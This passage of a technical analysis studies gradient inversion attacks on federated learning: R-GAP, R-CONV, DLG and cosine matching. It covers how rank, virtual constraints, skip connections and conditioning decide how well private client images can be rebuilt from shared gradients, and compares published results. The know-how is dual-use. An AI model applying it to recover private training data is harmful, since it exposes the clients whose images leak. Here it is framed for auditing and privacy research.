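Chen and Campbell's results support a distinction between full rank and any rank deficit. R-GAP's MSE was zero to four decimal places on the two networks with a score of 0, and between 0.035 and 0.055 on the other six. The three networks on their conference poster, with scores of 0, 0 and −2772, also fit this pattern.

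CNN4 Variant 2, which is not among the three, is the clearest exception. It leaked more than Variant 1 with all four methods that Chen and Campbell tested, even though its score is far lower (−6211 against −2772), which should mean less leakage. Their own method had an average MSE of 0.014 on Variant 2 and 0.061 on Variant 1.

Virtual constraints can explain the reversal. The first layer of Variant 2 has sixteen 5×5 filters and expands the image's 3,072 values to 12,544. That gives 9,472 virtual constraints, slightly more than the second layer's deficit of 9,316. The second layer has 3,228 independent equations for the image's 3,072 values, compared with 1,435 in Variant 1.

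| | CNN4 Variant 1 | CNN4 Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $c(\mathcal{M})$ | −2772 | −6211 |
| Second layer's deficit | 3,965 | 9,316 |
| Virtual constraints | 2,328 | 9,472 |
| R-GAP's index | 1,612 | −192 |

R-GAP's index, which has the opposite sign convention, ranks the two networks correctly. The wide first layer adds thousands of unknowns to the second layer, and each one lowers $c(\mathcal{M})$, which is supposed to indicate more protection. Chen and Campbell recommend choosing the network with the lower $c(\mathcal{M})$, but here that network leaks more.

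Each method's errors mostly fit this explanation. DLG can use the virtual constraints, and its MSE was nine times lower on Variant 2, while the MSE of R-GAP, which can't use them, fell by only about a quarter. But DLG's error on Variant 2 was still 0.095, so a negative index did not bring full recovery there either. The averages cover only two images, and the two networks also differ in kernel size and number of filters.

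R-GAP's index does not always predict which network is harder to attack. The index is 2,196 for CNN3 Variant 1 and 1,434 for CNN3 Variant 2, so by this measure, as by $c(\mathcal{M})$, Variant 1 should be harder. But in the 2021 experiment, COPA reconstructed both images more accurately from Variant 1, with MSEs of 0.051 and 0.077, than from Variant 2, where the MSE was 0.19 for each.

### How a skip connection can restore the rank

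A skip connection over a single layer does not change the number of equations. With no activation function, the output is $f=(W+I)x$ instead of $Wx$, which gives the same number of weight equations, and the gradient equations stay the same.

A skip over two layers can make a large difference, particularly around a bottleneck, where the first layer compresses its input and the second expands it again. Suppose the input has two entries, $(3,1)$. The first layer adds them to give 4, and the second copies that number into the first of two outputs and sets the other to zero. Without the skip, the output is $(4,0)$, so the weight equations reveal only the sum of the inputs. With the skip, the block adds its input to this result and outputs $(7,1)$. The observer now has

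$$2x_1+x_2=7,\qquad x_2=1,$$

and the solution is $(3,1)$.

Zhu and Blaschko derive the general condition. Let the block have input $x_1$, an intermediate value $x_2=W_1x_1$ and output $f=W_2x_2+x_1$. The observer has to find both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are $|x_1|+|x_2|$ unknowns. The output gives $|f|$ equations, the second layer's gradient gives $|W_2|$, where $|W_2|$ is the number of weights, and the relation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives another $|x_2|$. The block therefore has enough equations when

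$$|f|+|W_2|\ge|x_1|.$$

The condition does not depend on the size of the bottleneck. If the skip connection adds the input unchanged, $f$ has as many entries as $x_1$, so the condition always holds. For instance, suppose a block's first layer applies four 1×1 filters to 64 channels of 8×8 values. This layer's equations alone have a rank of 496 for 4,096 unknowns, but the skip connection supplies 4,096 equations from the block's output.

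A nonlinear activation inside the block makes the combined equations nonlinear, so a single pseudo-inverse cannot solve them. If the second layer's gradient equations determine $x_2$ by themselves, an observer can still solve for $x_2$ first and then recover the input by subtraction, as $x_1=f-W_2x_2$, without any equation from the first layer. If the network applies ReLU after the addition, the subtraction works only where the sum is positive.

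Zhu and Blaschko tried gradient matching on small networks, and the results matched what they expected from the counts. A skip connection over one layer had no effect, while one over a bottleneck allowed full recovery. In *SoK*, cutting some skip connections made recovery worse, which is consistent with these results. But a skip connection also makes the search easier, so these experiments cannot show that rank explains the whole difference.

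### What the counts leave out

The four-entry layer has three weight equations, two gradient equations and one redundancy, so the formula allows a rank of 4. The system has rank 4 when $\delta=(1,0,1)$ but only rank 3 when $\delta=(1,-2,1)$. Both cases have the same architecture and differ only in the gradient $\delta$, which depends on the data.

Such an exact coincidence is rare with smooth activation functions. Chen and Campbell, who used tanh, found the same deficits for both test images in the four-layer networks, before and after training. With ReLU, the rank often depends on the image, because every negative output removes a weight equation. *SPEAR++* (2025), a method for recovering batches from fully connected layers, assumes that ReLU sets half of the output gradient's entries to zero.

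The six 3×3 filters in CNN2 Variant 1 give 5,400 weight equations and 162 gradient equations, and with tanh the layer has full rank. If ReLU also removed half the weight equations here, 2,700 would remain. The number of redundant equations would normally fall from 36 to 6, because an identity that pairs two different filters needs outputs that ReLU has removed. The rank would then be at most $2700+162-6=2856$, which is 216 short of full rank. Another image might leave 60% of the outputs positive, which would give enough equations. For a ReLU network, an auditor therefore has to compute the rank on a range of real images instead of once per architecture.

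Counts also fail to predict some effects of changing a layer. In *SoK*, a gradient-matching attack on a small network did better when the kernels grew from 3×3 to 4×4 and much worse when they shrank to 1×1, as the number of gradient equations would suggest. But increasing the padding from 1 to 3 made recovery worse, although extra padding should do no harm according to the count. The network included max-pooling and dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, and the counting formulas cover neither.

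A layer can have full rank and still be nearly rank-deficient. With $\delta=(1,-2,1.01)$, the gradient equations of the four-entry layer become $0.01t-3.01=-3$ and $0.01t+3=3.01$. The rank is 4 and both equations give $t=1$. If each entry of the kernel's gradient is too large by 0.01, both give $t=2$, and every entry of the recovered input is off by 1. This error is as large as the one from the rank-deficient layer, even though the equations here determine the input.

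## How the error grows from layer to layer

The observer uses each recovered input to set up the equations for the preceding layer, so any error in that input carries over into those equations. If several layers in a row are badly conditioned, rounding error alone can grow enough to make the recovered image unrecognisable.

### The error of one step

At a given layer, the observer has only the estimates $\hat z=z+e_z$ and $\hat K=K+E_K$, because the output $z$ and the output gradient inside $K$ both come from the later layers. The weights $W$ are exact, and for now we treat the weight gradient $g$ as exact too. The observer stacks $W$ on $\hat K$ to form $\hat A$ and applies the pseudo-inverse of $\hat A$ to $(\hat z,\,g)$.

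The true input $x$ satisfies $Wx=z$ and $Kx=g$. Multiplying it by the observer's matrix gives $\hat A x=(z,\;g+E_Kx)$. The observer's right-hand side differs from this by $(e_z,\;-E_Kx)$, so

$$\hat x-x=-(I-\hat A^{\dagger}\hat A)\,x+\hat A^{\dagger}\begin{pmatrix}e_z\\-E_K\,x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation holds for errors of any size. The first term is minus the part of the true input that lies in the null space of $\hat A$. The second term is the pseudo-inverse applied to the inherited error. If the gradient has its own error $e_g$, from rounding or from noise the client adds, the lower entry becomes $e_g-E_Kx$.

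Chen and Campbell name three sources of error in R-GAP: the error in $z$ carried over from the succeeding layer, the choice of the smallest solution when many fit, and bad conditioning. All three appear in the equation, but Chen and Campbell omit $E_K$, the error in the coefficients of the gradient equations. These coefficients are also recovered values, and an error in them can do as much damage as an error in $z$.

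The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. The null-space term can never be longer than $x$ itself. The other term has the bound

$$\left\lVert \hat A^{\dagger}\begin{pmatrix}e_z\\-E_Kx\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert\le\frac{\sqrt{\lVert e_z\rVert^2+\lVert E_Kx\rVert^2}}{s_{\min}(\hat A)},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value.

With a rank deficit in the first layer, the observer can therefore lose at most the whole image. A deficit in a later layer can cause a larger error, because the remaining reconstruction steps may magnify the loss. This probably happened on CNN6-d, where R-GAP's MSE was 1.4. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, an entirely black reconstruction would have had a smaller error.

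The four-entry layer with the kernel $(1,-1)$ and the input $(1,2,0,1)$ shows the magnification. Its weight equations allow every input of the form $(t,\,t+1,\,t-1,\,t)$. With $\delta=(1,-1.99,1)$, the gradient equations become

$$0.01t-2.99=-2.98,\qquad 0.01t+2.99=3,$$

and both give $t=1$. If both gradient readings are too large by $e$, both equations give $t=1+100e$. An error of 0.001 thus shifts every entry of the input by 0.1. All five equations still hold exactly, so the residual gives no warning.

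The smallest singular value of this system is about 0.005, so solving it can magnify an error by a factor of up to 200. The error in the example grows from length $\sqrt2\,e$ to $200e$, a factor of 141.

### Two routes to the preceding layer

An error in the recovered input $x_{i+1}$ can reach layer $i$ through the output $z_i$ or through the output gradient $\delta_i$.

The observer obtains $z_i$ by undoing the activation, which divides a small error by the activation's slope. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 leaves errors in positive values unchanged and multiplies errors in negative values by 100. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so undoing it multiplies every error by at least 4. The factor is about 100 where the sigmoid's output is 0.99 and 1,000 where it is 0.999, and it has no upper limit.

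A sigmoid also loses relative precision when its input is close to zero. If $z=0.1$, the output is about 0.525, most of which is a constant 0.5 that contains no information about $z$. A relative error of $6\times10^{-8}$ in the output, typical of 32-bit rounding, becomes a relative error about 21 times as large in $z$.

Hascoet, Febvre and colleagues (2019), in *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training*, derived a formula for the leaky ReLU. They were not attacking anyone's data. To save memory during training, they recomputed each layer's input from its output instead of storing it, so they had a similar chain of inversions to control. They assumed that half the values are negative and that the error is small and equally large in every entry. For a negative slope $a$, their result means that the relative error grows by the factor

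$$\frac12\left(a+\frac1a\right).$$

The factor is 1.25 for a slope of 0.5, about 5 for a slope of 0.1 and about 50 for a slope of 0.01. The inverse step undoes the forward step for the signal, but the noise passes only through the inverse. Rounding error can be smaller than the formula predicts, because computers round small values more finely than large ones.

The other route starts in the activation's slope. Write $\sigma'$ for the true slopes and $\hat\sigma'$ for the observer's. The error in the output gradient is then

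$$e_{\delta_i}=\left(W_{i+1}^{\top}e_{\delta_{i+1}}\right)\odot\hat\sigma'+\left(W_{i+1}^{\top}\delta_{i+1}\right)\odot(\hat\sigma'-\sigma').$$

With a sigmoid, the slope is $x(1-x)$, so the error in the slope is at most about as large as the error in $x$. With a leaky ReLU, the slope is exactly right unless the error changes the sign of a value. In that case, the slope is computed as 0.01 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 0.01, and the corresponding entry of $\delta_i$ is wrong by a factor of 100.

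Suppose the observer has the exact $z$ and gradient for the four-entry layer, but has $-1.989$ instead of $-1.99$ for the middle entry of $\delta$. The recovered input is then about $(0.91,\,1.91,\,-0.09,\,0.91)$. An error of 0.001 in one coefficient has moved every entry by about 0.09.

A slightly larger error in the other direction changes the rank. If the observer estimates $-2$ for the middle entry, $\hat\delta$ sums to zero and $\hat A$ is rank-deficient, although the true matrix has full rank. The pseudo-inverse then returns roughly $(0,1,-1,0)$. An auditor who computes ranks from the true values would miss this failure.

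### Multiplication through the layers

Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the combined size of the errors in $x_i$ and $\delta_i$. Suppose that the step to layer $i$ multiplies inherited errors by at most $q_i$ and adds a new error of at most $\eta_i$, from rounding or a null space. Then

$$\varepsilon_i\le q_i\,\varepsilon_{i+1}+\eta_i.$$

For a network with $d$ convolutional layers, applying this repeatedly gives

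$$\varepsilon_1\le\eta_1+q_1\eta_2+q_1q_2\eta_3+\dots+q_1q_2\cdots q_d\,\varepsilon_{d+1},$$

where $\varepsilon_{d+1}$ is the error left by the fully connected layer. Every layer between an error and the image contributes a factor. *UniSteer* (2026), a paper on adapting robot controllers, proves a bound of the same form for a chain of approximate inverses.

If every $q_i$ is 5, an error of $10^{-7}$ grows to about 0.0016 after six layers and to about 1 after ten. The error becomes visible at the eighth layer, where it passes the usual threshold of about 0.01 per pixel. An observer who uses 64-bit arithmetic adds much less rounding error, but the gradient still contains the client's rounding. An auditor should therefore compute the test gradient at the precision that real clients use, because a simulation done entirely in 64-bit arithmetic would make the attack look more accurate than it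 is.

*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same problem in networks designed to be run backwards. In one common design, the singular values of the forward computation shrink towards zero as layers are added, so those of the inverse grow without limit. An exact inverse still exists mathematically, but a computer can no longer calculate it.

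The product of the factors is a worst case, because an error grows by the full $1/s_{\min}$ at every layer only if it points in the most sensitive direction each time. In a system with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 0.01 and the rest equal to 1, the worst-case magnification is 100, but a random error grows only about 3.3-fold on average. Least squares also discards the part of an error that no change in the input could produce. In the well-conditioned version of the four-entry layer, with $\delta=(1,0,1)$, an error of 0.1 in one gradient reading moved no entry of the recovered input by more than 0.05.

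Some of the growth may also be harmless. If a layer halves every value in the forward pass, solving for its input doubles both the error and the signal, so the relative error stays the same. An auditor plotting errors by layer should therefore divide each error by the size of that layer's true input.

The factors $q_i$ apply only to small errors, so the bound may fail when the error in $\delta$ is large. A large error can change the system itself, as it did when $\hat A$ lost rank.

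### What determines the singular values

For the weight equations alone, an auditor can find the singular values without building the large matrix. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, showed how to calculate them exactly from the kernel with two lines of code. A convolution treats each spatial frequency separately, so the problem reduces to one small matrix per frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The calculation assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the result for ordinary edges.

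The kernel $(1,-1)$, applied to a row of 32 pixels that wraps around, has singular values $2\lvert\sin(\pi m/32)\rvert$, where $m$ is the number of waves that fit in the row. Uniform brightness has $m=0$ and a singular value of 0, so the kernel removes it. The longest wave ($m=1$) has a singular value of about 0.196, so inverting the layer magnifies an error of that shape about fivefold. The kernel $(1,1)$ preserves uniform brightness but removes patterns that alternate between high and low from pixel to pixel, so errors in the recovered input appear as fine-grained noise.

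In a layer with both kernels, the squares of the two kernels' singular values add up to 4 at every frequency, so every singular value of the combined layer is 2 and its condition number is 1. Additional filters can therefore make recovery more accurate even when the layer already has full rank. Zhu and Blaschko report that width had a similar effect in their experiments with noisy gradients, and they attribute it to the additional equations.

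If the weight equations $W$ already have full rank, adding the gradient equations $K$ cannot make the smallest singular value smaller, because the combined system $A$ satisfies $\lVert Ax\rVert^2=\lVert Wx\rVert^2+\lVert Kx\rVert^2$ for any input $x$. The value calculated from the kernel alone is therefore a safe lower bound for early layers, where weight equations are plentiful. This bound doesn't help in a late layer that needs the gradient equations to reach full rank, because the singular values then depend on $\delta$ and hence on the image.

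*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that the singular values of convolutional layers with random Gaussian weights lie within a fixed interval with high probability. The lower end of such an interval depends on how many more equations (rows) than unknowns (columns) there are. Random square matrices often have some singular values close to zero, while those with more than twice as many rows as columns rarely do.

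The nearest thing to a theory of layer-by-layer recovery comes from Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*. A generative model turns a short list of numbers, the code, into an image, and they worked backwards from a noisy image to the code through $d$ layers with ReLU. If no pixel is off by more than $\epsilon$, their bound on the error in any entry of the code is

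$$\left(\frac2c\right)^{d}\epsilon,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly each layer's weights respond to a change in the input. It plays a similar role to the smallest singular value. The 2 arises because the observation can differ from the truth by $\epsilon$ and the fitted solution can differ from the observation by another $\epsilon$.

For random weights and layers that expand their input at least fivefold, they prove that a suitable $c$ exists, but it is at most 2, so the bound never shrinks with depth. In their experiments on two-layer networks, the error grew almost in proportion to the noise. They did not test how the error grew with depth.

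The theorem does not directly apply to gradient inversion. In the generators it covers, every layer's output is much larger than its input, so the weight equations suffice and their coefficients are exact. Image classifiers usually shrink the image as it passes through the layers, so the observer also needs gradient equations, whose coefficients themselves contain errors.

### Condition numbers measured on LeNet

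Zhu and Blaschko provide the most direct evidence that conditioning matters. They ran R-GAP and DLG on LeNet with two activation functions and measured the condition number of the stacked matrix $A$ at each convolutional layer. The values in the equations-per-unknown column hold if the layers are those of the earlier three-layer example, with twelve 5×5 filters each, and they exclude redundant equations.

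| | Equations per unknown | Sigmoid | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number, first layer | 1.2 | 18,000 | 1,200 |
| Condition number, second layer | 1.4 | 6,100 | 1,300 |
| Condition number, third layer | 5.5 | 32 | 14 |
| R-GAP's MSE | | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.5\times10^{-10}$ |
| DLG's MSE | | $3.7\times10^{-8}$ | $5.2\times10^{-2}$ |

With the same depth and filters, changing the activation from sigmoid to leaky ReLU lowered all three condition numbers and reduced R-GAP's MSE by a factor of about 700,000. Zhu and Blaschko conclude that the sigmoid's higher condition numbers let errors from later layers grow in earlier ones. That fits the theory, but inverting the sigmoid also magnifies errors before the pseudo-inverse step, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

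The third layer has by far the largest surplus of equations and by far the lowest condition number, as expected from the results on random matrices. The first two layers have full rank by a narrow margin, and their condition numbers are hundreds of times higher than the third layer's with the sigmoid and almost a hundred times higher with leaky ReLU. When the margin is this small, an auditor should check more than the rank.

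Part of the sigmoid's disadvantage may come from how R-GAP stacks the equations. Each sigmoid shrinks the output gradient at least fourfold, so the rows of $K$ become small compared with those of $W$. Any direction that only the gradient equations can determine then has a small singular value. Multiplying both sides of the gradient equations by a suitable constant would lower the condition number without changing the exact solution, so a high condition number is weak evidence that a layer is safe.

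These figures also show that the worst-case bound is loose. The three condition numbers multiply to about $3.6\times10^9$ for the sigmoid and $2.2\times10^7$ for leaky ReLU, so a rounding error of $6\times10^{-8}$ could grow to a relative error of about 200 for the sigmoid and 1.3 for leaky ReLU. The measured errors per pixel were about 0.01 for the sigmoid and 0.00001 for leaky ReLU, four to five orders of magnitude smaller.

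DLG shows the opposite pattern, with a much larger error for leaky ReLU than for the sigmoid. Zhu and Blaschko argue that the sigmoid's higher condition numbers force DLG towards a better result. This is unconvincing, because in a badly conditioned system the input can change a lot while the equations hardly change, which should make the search harder. The kink in leaky ReLU is a more likely cause, since DLG's search relies on smooth derivatives.

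### Evidence on depth

*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* plots R-GAP's error at every layer for two networks, one with six convolutional layers and one with ten. The error accumulates towards the image, which the paper calls "cumulative exploding error". The paper also notes that reconstructions get worse in deeper networks even though these have more parameters, and therefore more gradient entries. The plots do not show why the error grows in these two networks. The deeper one has additional systems to solve, but the paper does not report their condition numbers. A few badly conditioned layers could produce the same curve as steady growth at every layer.

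Chen and Campbell's small networks show that depth alone is not enough to cause large errors. Two of them have full rank and the same first layer of six 3×3 filters, but one has a single convolutional layer and the other has two. R-GAP's MSE rounds to zero on both, while its PSNR is 197 dB with one layer and 181 dB with two. These PSNR values take 255 as the largest pixel value and correspond to average errors of about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-7}$ on the scale used for the MSE. The error is therefore about six times larger with the second convolutional layer.

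A rank deficit increased the error far more. In a network whose single convolutional layer was rank-deficient, the average error was about 0.19, roughly five million times that of the full-rank network of the same depth.

If each additional layer also increased the error sixfold, the error would become visible after about six more layers. This extrapolation is based on only two images and one added layer, and adding that layer also changed the size of the fully connected layer after it.

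Training can change the error without changing the rank. On CNN4 Variant 1, R-GAP's MSE rose from 0.055 to 0.217 after Chen and Campbell trained the network, while on Variant 2 it fell from 0.041 to 0.034. They had expected reconstructions to get worse because trained networks produce smaller gradients. They acknowledge that their score does not account for condition numbers, and they did not report those numbers before and after training, so conditioning is only a possible explanation for the rise on Variant 1.

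The closest thing to a controlled study of depth is the work on memory-saving training. Hascoet and colleagues varied the number of layers and the negative slope of the leaky ReLU on CIFAR-10 and found that these two settings affected the numerical error most. They also trained each network twice, once with recomputed inputs and once with stored ones. Accuracy was similar when the network was shallow or the slope was close to 1. As depth increased, accuracy kept improving with stored inputs but got worse with recomputed ones.

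That experiment isolates the harm done by accumulated error, but not the error from solving a convolution. Hascoet and colleagues used a special design in which inverting a convolution takes only a subtraction, and they found that this step added negligible error. Their errors came from the activation functions and from batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. Gradient inversion also uses a pseudo-inverse to solve each convolution, which can add further error.

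No published study of gradient inversion appears to have varied depth while holding rank and conditioning fixed. An auditor who has the private image can at least find where the error arises by solving each layer's system twice, once with the recovered $z$ and $\delta$ and once with their true values. The error that remains with the true values originates in that layer, and the rest comes from later layers.

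*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* states that pooling layers and skip connections would make errors accumulate in recursive attacks. This is doubtful for skip connections. If the observer has recovered a block's output $f$ and its intermediate value $x_2$, the input is $x_1=f-W_2x_2$. The error in $x_1$ is at most the error in $f$ plus $\lVert W_2\rVert$ times the error in $x_2$. This step doesn't divide by a small singular value, so it may magnify errors less than solving an ordinary layer would.

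### When errors do not multiply

When the activation is ReLU and the method uses only gradient equations, as R-CONV does, a recovered input affects the recovery of the preceding layer's input only through the ReLU slopes, which are all 0 or 1. This is a numerical advantage that Eltaras and colleagues do not discuss.

Suppose the recovered input of a late layer is wrong by 0.0001 in every entry, but the observer still correctly identifies the active units, those with output above zero. The ReLU slopes are then exact. The observer computes $\delta_i$ by the same multiplications that the client used in backpropagation, starting from the bias gradient, so the error of 0.0001 does not spread to earlier layers. The image's error then depends on rounding in $\delta_1$ and on the conditioning of the first layer's own system, not on the product of all the layers' magnifications. The same is true of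 leaky ReLU as long as the observer uses only gradient equations and gets every sign right.

A single mistake about which units are active can ruin the recovery. In the earlier ReLU example, the input is $(1,2,0,1)$, and the kernel $(1,-1)$ produces $(0,2,0)$ after activation. The gradient passed back to that filter is $(3,1,-2)$, so its true output gradient is $(0,1,0)$. If the observer recovers the first output as a tiny positive number and treats that unit as active, the output gradient becomes $(3,1,0)$. The four gradient equations are then

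$$3x_1+x_2=2,\quad 3x_2+x_3=0,\quad x_1+x_2+2x_3=3,\quad x_2+x_3+2x_4=4.$$

Their exact solution is about $(0.81,\,-0.44,\,1.31,\,1.56)$, which is far from the true input. The system has as many equations as unknowns, so there is no residual to reveal the error. If another ReLU came before this layer, the negative value would reveal it, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

Lei and colleagues found the same weakness in their method, which depends critically on knowing which units are active. Their theorem requires enough units to have outputs well above the noise, and the required output level rises with every layer the noise has passed through.

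Such mistakes are more frequent when more values lie close to zero. Suppose a layer has 3,072 outputs, with values before activation spread evenly between −1 and 1. On average, only 0.0015 of them lie between 0 and $10^{-6}$, so an error of that size will rarely cause a mistake. About 1.5 lie between 0 and 0.001, so an error of that size will often cause at least one. The method can therefore tolerate small errors over many layers and then fail abruptly.

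The published results are consistent with this but do not test it. Eltaras and colleagues report an average MSE of $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for R-CONV on their reduced version of LeNet and $2.9\times10^{-9}$ on their reduced version of CNN6. The deeper network had the smaller error, the opposite of what steady multiplication would produce. But the two networks also have different filters, the images were different, and both averages may combine results from several activation functions. A direct test would record the error at every layer, along with the largest value recovered for an inactive unit and the smallest recovered for an active one. As long as the first value is below the second, the observer can choose a threshold that separates all the active units from the inactive ones.

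## Comparison with attacks that match gradients by optimisation

R-GAP and R-CONV solve for one layer's input at a time and use each solution to set up the equations for the next layer. In gradient matching, the observer guesses an image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient resembles the observed one.

### From DLG to image priors

In DLG, the observer starts from random noise in place of the image and label, and changes both to reduce the squared distance

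$$\min_{x',\,y'}\;\sum_i\left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell(x',y')}{\partial W_i}-g_i\right\rVert^2,$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the guesses and $g_i$ is the observed weight gradient of layer $i$. Zhu and colleagues minimised this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from its earlier steps, and ran 1,200 iterations per image. Each step needs the derivative of a gradient, so the network must be twice differentiable. They therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid and removed the strides. They also used only random, untrained weights.

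Geiping and colleagues argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the network already fits the image, while its direction carries the information about the content. They also pointed out that L-BFGS in effect approximates third derivatives, which works badly with ReLU. Their attack minimises

$$1-\frac{\langle g(x),\,g^*\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

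where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the guess and $g^*$ the observed one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises noisy images. The search keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and its steps use only the sign of each derivative.

They compared the two objectives on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with 16 restarts for L-BFGS. The table gives the average PSNR.

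| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance with smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, untrained | 46.3 dB | 18.0 dB |
| LeNet, trained | 13.2 dB | 18.1 dB |
| ResNet20-4, untrained | 10.3 dB | 19.8 dB |
| ResNet20-4, trained | 6.9 dB | 14.0 dB |

Matching gradients by squared distance works far better than matching them by cosine similarity on the small, smooth, untrained network for which Zhu and colleagues designed it, but worse in every other case. The cosine attack is more dependable, but its reconstructions are never precise. At 18 dB, the typical error is about 0.13 per pixel, which is small enough for a picture to be recognisable but far larger than the errors of a successful layer-by-layer recovery.

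Ignoring the gradient's length is also a drawback in the two-class networks that have twin data. In these networks, every brighter or darker copy of the image gives a gradient with the same direction, so the cosine distance is the same for all the copies, and the smoothness penalty biases the reconstruction towards the darker ones.

Total variation is the simplest image prior (an assumption about what images look like). *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger ones. Some attacks search over the short input code of a pre-trained image generator instead of over pixels. That leaves far fewer unknowns, and every candidate looks realistic. But Guo and colleagues find that such attacks recover only the general content of the image. A sharp, plausible picture is therefore not proof that the gradient revealed the original.

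### One search instead of a chain of equations

Gradient matching fits all layers at once, so every candidate satisfies the virtual constraints that R-GAP leaves out. It can improve a poor value at the next iteration, whereas R-GAP never revises a layer after solving it. It also doesn't need to invert any layers, so it can run on networks with max-pooling and never builds the large matrix $A$.

In exchange, the observer gives up the guarantee that a solvable problem will be solved. The objective is non-convex, so moving downhill can lead away from the answer. A network with a single weight shows this. If the weight is 1, the input is $x$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})$, the gradient is $-x/(1+e^{x})$. A true input of $-1$ gives an observed gradient of about 0.731, which no other input produces.

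If the search starts at $x=3$, the gradient there is about $-0.142$. For every $x$ above about 1.28, increasing $x$ brings the gradient closer to zero and hence closer to 0.731. The search therefore moves to ever larger inputs, and the squared distance levels off at about 0.53. A search that starts at $x=1$ converges directly to the correct input.

In an attack that matches gradients by optimisation, the observer can tell that a run has failed because its gradients don't match the observed ones, and can restart from a different initial guess. R-GAP has no equivalent check at a rank-deficient layer, where a wrong input can satisfy every equation.

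Restarts make the search even slower. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* estimates that a single attack takes about 10,000 iterations, or about 100,000 if the observer also tunes the settings. By contrast, R-GAP solves one linear system per layer.

### R-GAP and DLG on a six-layer network

Zhu and Blaschko compared the two methods on CNN6 and on CNN6-d, the version with a rank-deficient layer. The table gives the MSE.

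| | CNN6, CIFAR-10 | CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | CNN6, MNIST | CNN6-d, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GAP | 0.010 | 1.4 | 0.00019 | 0.0090 |
| DLG | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.00042 | 0.0012 |

R-GAP is more accurate on the full-rank network and DLG on the rank-deficient one, for both sets of images.

Zhu and Blaschko helped DLG by giving it the true label and by using random weights, since DLG tends to fail on trained networks. But they also used leaky ReLU activations, which work badly with DLG, as the LeNet results showed. R-GAP's lead on CNN6 may therefore depend as much on the activation as on the rank.

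Neither method recovers CIFAR-10 images precisely from CNN6 gradients. The MSEs correspond to typical per-pixel errors of 0.10 for R-GAP and 0.22 for DLG, both easily visible.

### Ten tests on smaller networks

Chen and Campbell ran R-GAP, DLG and the cosine attack on eight untrained networks with two to four layers, and again on two of them after training. Each MSE in the table is an average over only two images.

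| Network | Full rank | R-GAP | DLG | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 Variant 1 | Yes | 0.0000 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| CNN2 Variant 2 | No | 0.035 | $2.2\times10^{8}$ | 0.33 |
| CNN3 Variant 1 | No | 0.053 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| CNN3 Variant 2 | No | 0.052 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| CNN3 Variant 3 | Yes | 0.0000 | $3.8\times10^{17}$ | 0.23 |
| CNN3 Variant 4 | No | 0.043 | $5.1\times10^{13}$ | 0.51 |
| CNN4 Variant 1 | No | 0.055 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
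| CNN4 Variant 2 | No | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.22 |
| CNN4 Variant 1, trained | No | 0.22 | $7.6\times10^{8}$ | 0.80 |
| CNN4 Variant 2, trained | No | 0.034 | 406 | 0.74 |

R-GAP has the lowest error in every row, including the rank-deficient ones. The networks used tanh, which is smooth, so a kink in the activation cannot explain DLG's failures here. These failures are most striking on the two full-rank networks, where DLG ended far from the image even though the equations determine it almost exactly.

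These results still exaggerate the difference. An MSE of $10^{17}$ means that the search diverged to enormous pixel values, and an observer would discard such a run or limit the pixels to their known range. Chen and Campbell also ran DLG for only 300 iterations, a quarter of the number in the original paper.

The cosine results also look suspiciously poor. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey picture has an MSE of at most 0.25 from any image, and the attack did worse than that on five of the eight untrained networks. Geiping and colleagues reached 18 dB on an untrained LeNet, which corresponds to an MSE of about 0.016. Either Chen and Campbell measured pixels on a wider scale, or their version of the attack was much weaker than the original. If they used a wider scale, converting to 0 to 1 would shrink all the errors by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

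### R-CONV and DLG

Eltaras and colleagues report an average MSE of $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for R-CONV and 0.0933 for DLG, on a few images from CIFAR-100 and MNIST. R-CONV took about 6 seconds per image and DLG about 61. The times are not directly comparable because DLG ran on LeNet and R-CONV ran on the version with fewer filters.

Much of the difference in accuracy probably comes from the activation function. Eltaras and colleagues observed that DLG gets significantly worse when ReLU replaces the sigmoid, while R-CONV does not. Zhu and Blaschko saw the same pattern with leaky ReLU. With a sigmoid, the error they measured for DLG on LeNet was lower than R-CONV's average error.

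The jumps in ReLU's slope mislead the search because the derivative guiding it contains no information about upcoming jumps. The comparison therefore supports R-CONV for ReLU networks, but doesn't show that R-CONV is generally more accurate than gradient matching.

### Which method works better in which case

On shallow, full-rank networks, the layer-by-layer methods are faster and usually more accurate. The main exception is a small network with sigmoids, where DLG can be as good or better.

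Neither method can identify the true image without a prior if the first layer has a rank deficit. If the deficit is in a later layer, gradient matching can benefit from the virtual constraints, though the search may still fail to find the image.

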